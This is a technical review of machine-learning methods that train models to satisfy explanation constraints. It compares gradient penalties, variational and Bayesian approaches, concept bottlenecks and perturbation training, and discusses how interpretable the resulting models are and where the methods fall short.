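Pukdee and colleagues first tested the methods on synthetic regression problems. They drew inputs with d = 100 features from a Gaussian distribution and used a randomly initialized model from the learner's model class as the target. The learner had between 10 and 50 labelled examples, M = 1,000 unlabelled ones, and k = 20 annotated with the target's exact gradient. They compared the variational method with the penalty method, self-training, and ordinary training on labels, averaging the results over five random seeds.

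With a linear target, both methods that used explanations did much better than ordinary training. This is unsurprising, because a linear model with 100 slopes and an intercept has 101 unknowns, and 50 labels can't determine them all. The exact gradient gives all the slopes, so only the intercept is left to learn.

The second target was a two-layer network with 10 hidden units. The variational method clearly had the lowest error when labels were scarce, but self-training caught up when there were more labels. The comparison favors explanations because 20 exact gradients contain 2,000 numbers, about twice as many as the network has weights, while 50 labels contain only 50.

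The methods differed most clearly in their input gradients at new test points. The variational method's students had gradients closest to the target's, even though no step applied the constraint to the students directly. Self-training reached a similar prediction error, but nothing in its training constrains the gradients. The penalty method did worse because meeting the constraint on its 20 annotated inputs did not carry over to new ones. The teacher has the same 20 annotations, but its predictions must also match the student's on 1,000 other inputs, which may make it harder to fit the annotations with slopes that are wrong everywhere else.

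Unlabelled data also gives the variational method an advantage over the penalty method that has nothing to do with explanations. Appendix L makes a fairer comparison by training a model with the penalty method, using it to label the unlabelled examples, and training a new model on all the data. This combination also did worse than the variational method, especially with few labels, and the extra round of training weakened its agreement with the constraint. Pukdee and colleagues take this as support for reapplying the constraint over several rounds.

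Another algorithm in the paper uses exact gradients to recover a two-layer network without gradient descent. In each region of the input space, the network's gradient is the sum of the contributions of the units active there. A learner with a gradient from every region can identify the sums that contain only one unit's contribution. But 10 hidden units divide the space into 1,024 regions. Even if all the regions are equally likely, a learner needs about 10,000 annotated inputs to cover every one with 95% probability, according to the counting argument in the proof. With 100 units, the number is impractically large.

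### Tests with imperfect explanations

Experts rarely know exact gradients, so Pukdee and colleagues repeated the network experiment with increasing amounts of random noise in the annotations. The penalty method did poorly at high noise levels. The variational method was much less sensitive to noise and still clearly beat self-training when labels were scarce.

They also compared noisy gradients with noisy outputs, where the constraint pulls the model towards a corrupted copy of the target's predictions. Noisy outputs helped when labels were few, but with more labels they did not help and could make the penalty method worse than ordinary training. With slightly noisy gradients, the penalty method beat ordinary training when labels were few and matched it when there were more, because the constraint still allowed models with low error. Both results fit the trade-off in Theorem 3.2.

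The tests on real data used YouTube comments and Yelp reviews from WRENCH, a benchmark for learning from weak labelers. Each task had 10 to 50 labelled texts, 500 unlabelled texts and 150 texts with explanations. A single weak labeler supplied an approximate gradient along two features. The classifier was again a two-layer network with 10 hidden units, and the variational method ran for two rounds. The results are averages over 40 seeds.

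The variational method had the highest accuracy for most label counts. The plotted accuracies range from about 68% to 85% on YouTube and from about 56% to 72% on Yelp, where random guessing would get 50%. An explanation that covers two features of a text can therefore be useful, but the resulting classifiers are weak. The weak labeler could have annotated all 500 unlabelled texts with no extra effort. Pukdee and colleagues report only accuracy for these tasks, so their evidence that the variational method meets constraints better on new data comes from the synthetic problems.

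### Choosing the settings

Further experiments on the synthetic networks varied one setting at a time and give some guidance on using the method.

The penalty method depends most on the number of annotations, k. When Pukdee and colleagues raised k from 20 to as many as 200, the penalty method beat ordinary training only when k was large enough, while the variational method beat it throughout. Increasing the unlabelled data from 100 examples to as many as 1,000 improved the variational method and self-training at similar rates, so someone with plenty of unlabelled data but no explanations can get part of the benefit from self-training alone.

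Increasing the number of rounds from 3 to 10 generally helped. Varying the weight λ between 0.1 and 100 showed no clear trend, and raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.4 made little difference. The results for λ and the tolerance come from tests with exact gradients, so they don't justify skipping tuning on real tasks.

In the test of smaller teachers, the target network had 100 hidden units. Teachers with 6 or 8 units performed as well as one with 10, and sometimes better. With 2 or 4 units, performance dropped sharply because the teacher could no longer both approximate the student and meet the constraint. The test included no teacher with more than 10 units, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a full-size teacher would have added.

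The variational method's advantage shrank as the number of features rose from 25 to 100. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling high-dimensional data and of using a gradient with as many components as the input. The result doesn't contradict Theorem 4.1, in which the saving grows with dimension, because the theorem concerns linear models that already meet the constraint, while these experiments trained neural networks with a limited number of annotations.

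The experiments used small networks and no images. The largest network had a single hidden layer of 100 units, and no test used more than about 80 labels.

### Putting the knowledge into a prior

Sam, Pukdee and Kolter, three of the five authors, returned to the problem with other colleagues in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (2024), and their tests included an image task. They used the explanation loss to shape a probability distribution over networks. A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The distribution before training is called the prior. Training on labelled data turns the prior into a posterior, and the final prediction is an average over networks sampled from the posterior. The usual prior is a Gaussian that encodes nothing about the task.

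Sam and colleagues learn a better prior from unlabelled data. They look for a Gaussian distribution q over the weights w that maximizes

E[−Σ φ(h_w, x)² / 2τ²] − KL(q ‖ p),

where the expectation is over networks drawn from q, p is the usual prior, and KL measures how far q departs from it. The first term favours networks with low explanation loss. Here τ controls how strongly, and as it grows q returns to the usual prior. Labels enter only afterwards, when standard sampling methods turn q into a posterior. The explanation loss is therefore needed only while learning the prior, and each further network sampled from the posterior avoids its cost.

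Ravikumar and colleagues tested two-layer networks on three prediction tasks, averaging results over five random seeds. For Decoy MNIST, the constraint was to ignore the background of the digit, which contains the misleading square. For MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, the constraint was a clinical rule about when to treat low blood pressure. For a double pendulum with friction, the constraint was that the predicted energy must not increase.

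| Task | Performance, usual prior | Performance, learned prior | φ, usual prior | φ, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST (accuracy, higher is better) | 76.4% | 78.2% | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| MIMIC-IV (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.6981 | 0.6983 | 0.1624 | 0.1619 |
| Pendulum (error, lower is better) | 0.0036 | 0.0041 | 0.0319 | 0.0025 |

The learned prior clearly improved compliance on the digits and the pendulum, but the gains in prediction were small. The difference on MIMIC-IV was within the margin of error, and prediction error on the pendulum rose slightly. Sam and colleagues point out that the pendulum task already had 18,000 labelled examples, so it needed little prior knowledge.

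This comparison included only Bayesian networks without the domain knowledge as alternatives, so it doesn't establish whether a learned prior is better than a penalty. The abstract of a workshop version, *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge*, describes the approach as comparable to frequentist methods, which train a model without a distribution over its weights. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues had reported about 96% with a direct gradient penalty, although differences in setup may account for some of the gap.

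Researchers can also transfer a learned prior to a different network without access to the original explanation loss. Sam and colleagues trained a prior for a larger network so that its average predictions matched those of the prior learned for a smaller network. On Decoy MNIST, networks drawn from the transferred prior had an average explanation loss of 0.0015 before any training on labels, compared with 0.50 under the usual prior. A hospital could share a prior that reflects its clinical rules without releasing the rules.

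## Whether the trained model is interpretable by design

A model is interpretable by design if it is built or trained so that people can follow how it reaches its answers without a separate tool to explain them afterwards. Pukdee and colleagues do not use the phrase, but they write that earlier methods of training on explanations lead to models that "inherently satisfy" desirable properties and are therefore more trustworthy. Reading this as a claim of interpretability by design is an inference, which the definition of a CE model only partly supports.

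### What a user learns about a CE model

With the 0–1 loss, a user of a CE model knows that its explanation falls outside the allowed set on at most a fraction τ of inputs, plus the slack from Proposition 3.1 if the evidence comes from a sample. The user doesn't know which inputs those are. If 5% of pneumonia patients have asthma, a model can break the doctor's rule for every asthmatic patient and still be a CE model at τ = 0.05.

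A user also learns little from the constraint about how the model computes its answer. A rule about asthma doesn't restrict the effects of age, blood pressure or any other feature, and a large neural network that satisfies the rule is as hard to interpret as one that doesn't. Theorem 4.2 uses a much tighter constraint, which ties every slope to that of a reference network h′, but a user then understands the new network only as well as h′. So it is a problem that Pukdee and colleagues suggest taking explanations from large "teacher" models, which may be opaque. Small linear models are easy to interpret with or without the constraint.

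### Building the explanation into the architecture

Concept bottleneck models come closer to the usual meaning of "interpretable by design". They first estimate a list of concepts that people have named, then predict the answer from those estimates alone. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that classifies photographs of rooms. It mistakenly detects a bed, with a strength of 0.8, and gets the room wrong. If a user sets the bed's value to 0, the prediction changes to "living room" without retraining. The second stage is often a linear model, so the user can also see how much each concept contributed.

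In the terms of *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, the concept estimates are an explanation g(h, x), and an annotator's concept labels define the allowed set C(x). Unlike in a CE model, the architecture makes the answer depend on this explanation at every input, with no tolerance. A CE model's gradient describes how its output responds to small changes in the input but doesn't reveal the computation behind that output.

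However, the bottleneck makes only the second stage readable. The first stage is usually a deep network, and the architecture doesn't ensure that its score for "bed" responds only to beds. A score can carry extra information about the input, which researchers call leakage. For example, the difference between 0.80 and 0.81 could encode something unrelated to beds, so some designers allow only discrete scores. If the list of concepts omits something the task requires, either accuracy drops or the missing information leaks through. A longer list or a more complex second stage can restore accuracy, but either change makes the model harder to read.

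Early work assumed that annotators had labelled every concept in the dataset, which is rare in practice. Many recent systems use a language model to propose the concepts and a vision-language model to detect them. The number of works per year in Knab and colleagues' survey rose from 2 in 2020 to 50 in 2025, and more than 80% of the surveyed works dealt only with images.

### Predicting what the model will do

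Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a definition that applies to both kinds of model. A model is interpretable to a user if the user's own reasoning gives the same result as the model's on every input. They call this inference equivariance. Suppose a model takes two numbers describing a digit and outputs 1 or 0. The user translates the two inputs as "one" and "red", and the output as "even". The user can either run the model and translate its output, or translate the inputs and work out whether the digit is even. The model is interpretable to this user if both routes always give the same answer.

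Under this definition, interpretability depends on the user and comes in degrees, since the routes may agree on only some inputs. Agreement on a sample doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere, and a full check is rarely possible. For example, a 10 × 10 image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Concepts make a full check manageable. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything relevant to the answer, and the model's concepts mean what the user takes them to mean, the user has only 1,024 combinations to check.

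A CE model generally fails this test. A doctor who knows only that the model obeys the asthma rule can't work out a patient's predicted risk. At most, the doctor might predict that if two patients differ only in asthma, the asthmatic patient will get at least as high a risk as the other.

A gradient constraint doesn't guarantee even that. Hospitals record asthma as 0 or 1, and the expected explanation loss depends only on slopes at inputs that occur in the data. Let a be the asthma entry, and suppose the risk score contains the term 2a³ − 3a². Its slope is zero at both a = 0 and a = 1, so the model meets the doctor's constraint for every patient, with τ = 0. Yet asthma lowers the score by 1, because the slope is negative between 0 and 1, where there are no patients.

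A different explanation fixes this. g(h, x) can be any function of the model and the input, so it can be the change in output when the asthma entry switches from 0 to 1. Requiring this change not to be negative expresses the doctor's sentence directly. Computing the change also takes two predictions instead of a slope, so training doesn't need double backpropagation. With τ = 0, the doctor could correctly predict that switching the entry to 1 won't lower the output, but still couldn't predict the risk itself.

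### Slopes and larger changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most common explanation methods can do no better than guessing when used to infer how a model behaves as its inputs change. The theorem covers feature-scoring methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

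The problem appears even with a single feature, where completeness forces the score to equal f(x) minus the baseline average. Changing f far from x shifts that average without changing f near x, so a function that rises at x and one that falls there can get the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this construction to many features. For any test based on the scores, the guaranteed true positive rate is no higher than the worst-case false positive rate. This result requires a model class rich enough to contain the altered functions, such as neural networks of reasonable size.

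Pukdee and colleagues cite this result but don't discuss whether it affects their constraints. The theorem doesn't cover the input gradient, which is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is a perfect test of whether a sufficiently small change in a feature matters. But the theorem does affect constraints on SHAP scores, which the framework also permits. A rule that blood pressure must have a SHAP score of zero for some patient would not determine whether a small rise in blood pressure raises or lowers that patient's predicted risk.

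Imposing a constraint during training also rules out some models, which reading a score afterwards does not. If the slope for blood pressure had to be at least zero everywhere, the user would know without a score that predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises. But a CE model meets its constraint only on average over the data, so its predicted risk can still fall with rising blood pressure where data are scarce.

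Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether each method could predict the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient did much better than chance on some tabular tasks, but on images it was no better than the others. None of these networks had been trained under an explanation constraint, so constrained networks might have more informative gradients.

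Their alternative is to run the model on changed inputs. They calculate that, for ten features of a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, two runs per patient are enough.

### Training against perturbations

Heo and colleagues also found that models trained with gradient penalties can have the right slopes at the training points but still respond wrongly to larger changes in the input. In a toy problem with one relevant and one irrelevant feature, the penalty correctly made the decision boundary vertical at every training point, but the boundary curved between the points. It straightened only when they added a strong penalty on the size of the weights, which smooths the whole model.

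Their Theorem 1 gives a corresponding result for Gaussian process regression, a method that infers a smooth function from data. Even if the slope for the irrelevant feature is exactly zero at every training point, changing that feature changes the output by at least an amount that depends on how smooth the functions are. This amount is small only if the functions are very smooth. In a neural network, the smoothing can't be confined to the irrelevant features, so it also limits how well the model can use the relevant ones.

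They therefore train the model to withstand changes to the irrelevant features, by minimizing the average over the training examples of

ℓ(h(x), y) + α·max over ε of ℓ(h(x + ε), y),

where ε may change only the irrelevant features, each by at most κ, and α sets the weight of the second term. One version uses gradient steps to search for the most damaging change. Another calculates an upper bound on the damage from all allowed changes, but this works well only for small networks.

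The table shows each method's accuracy on the group of images it handled worst, averaged over three runs. In the digit task, half of each image is a decoy that reveals the label in training, and the two halves randomly swap places. In the other tasks, the irrelevant features are the background behind a plant's leaf and the coloured patches in skin photographs.

| Training method | Digits with decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
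|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Perturbation search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Perturbation bound | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Bound and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

In Heo and colleagues' experiments, the gradient penalty beat training on labels alone in all three tasks, and combining it with perturbations gave the best result in every task. These results support a milder conclusion than the one in the slides for their conference talk, where they describe methods like the gradient penalty as popular but not effective.

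Training on perturbations alone works poorly when many features are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has D irrelevant features, each an exact copy of the label, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise. They train it on random perturbations of the irrelevant features. If the noise has variance 1/10, the relevant feature gets a weight of 10/(10 + D), which is 50% for ten irrelevant features and 9% for a hundred.

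The gradient penalty can achieve a low explanation loss by making the model less sensitive to everything. On the digits, it made the slopes in the decoy half tiny, but they were still 26% as large as those in the digit half because the penalty had flattened both. With the perturbation bound, the decoy slopes were much larger in absolute terms but only 5% as large as the digit slopes. A user who wants to know whether the model ignores the decoy should therefore compare the slopes in the two halves.

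The perturbation approach also fits Pukdee and colleagues' definitions, since the largest change in output from altering the irrelevant features is a function of h and x. Neither group tested its method against the other's. Training on perturbations gives a user better evidence of which features the model ignores, but it doesn't show how the model uses the other features.

### When the constraint is wrong or incomplete

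Pukdee and colleagues warn that badly specified constraints can lead to inaccurate or discriminatory predictions and harm people who are already marginalized. A model that fully obeys a biased rule has an explanation loss of zero, so someone has to examine the rule. Examining the rule is easier than examining a network if the rule is a short sentence about asthma, but not if it is the gradient of another network. If a hospital shares only a learned prior, as Sam and colleagues' method allows, outsiders can't examine the rules.

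Even a sensible rule can shift errors from one group of patients to another. In the skin-lesion task, the network that Heo and colleagues trained on labels alone correctly classified 55.9% of benign lesions without a patch and 79.6% of cancers. With the gradient penalty, the figures were 67.1% and 63.2%. None of the cancer images has a patch, so the first network could use a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Discouraging this shortcut reduced false alarms but made the network miss more cancers. Adding the perturbation search to the penalty raised these figures to 69.6% and 70.4%. A user who knew only that the training discouraged reliance on patches would not expect the extra missed cancers.

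### Stating constraints on concepts

Experts often want to constrain something that no single input feature represents, such as the background of an image. One option is to look for such concepts inside a trained network, often with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's internal activations as combinations of a few concepts from a long list. But retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce very different concepts, so a constraint on "concept 17" could mean something else after every run.

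Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, study when the activations determine the concepts. They treat the concepts as hidden variables with an unknown distribution, and assume an unknown mixing process turns them into activations. The concepts are identifiable if any two permitted models that produce the same distribution of activations have the same concepts, apart from harmless differences such as their order.

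Their Theorem 4.2 concerns two models that fit the same activations. Under its conditions, some function converts one model's concepts into the other's. This function must preserve the assumptions about the concepts' distribution and the assumptions about mixing. If only harmless functions preserve both, the concepts are identifiable.

For example, suppose the concepts are independent, each has variance 1, and the mixing is linear. These assumptions leave only rotations and reflections. If all the concepts have Gaussian distributions, any rotation fits equally well, so the concepts are not identifiable. If at most one is Gaussian, only changes of order and sign remain. (Squires and Ravikumar mention only changes of order, but replacing a concept with its negative also satisfies their assumptions.)

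For sparse autoencoders, suppose at most s concepts are active at once and a matrix G mixes them linearly into activations. If every set of 2s columns of G is linearly independent, the concepts are unique up to order and scale. Two combinations of s concepts can differ in up to 2s places, so this condition prevents them from producing the same activations. Ordinary training doesn't enforce it. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking G after training, but an exact check is NP-hard and therefore impractical for large matrices.

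A faster check uses the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. With 32 active concepts, the check guarantees the condition only if this value is below 1/63, or about 0.016, which is strict for a long list of related concepts. Passing the check establishes uniqueness only among models that meet the same condition. The theory also assumes unlimited data and a correct class of models.

Squires and Ravikumar's result affects which constraints on concepts make sense, although they are concerned with steering and unlearning and don't discuss explanation constraints. Doubling the scale of a concept halves the slope of the output with respect to it, so a rule that concept 1 must matter more than concept 2 can hold at one scale and fail at another that fits the data equally well. A rule that a slope must not be negative still holds after a change of scale but can fail after a change of sign,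 although many sparse autoencoders prevent sign changes by keeping concept values at zero or above. A rule that a concept must not matter at all still holds after either change.

An expert would still have to recognize which of the extracted concepts is the background. The definition of Barbiero and colleagues requires this translation, and uniqueness doesn't provide it. Squires and Ravikumar propose extending their framework to weak supervision, in which extra information about the concepts, such as the results of interventions, helps identify them.
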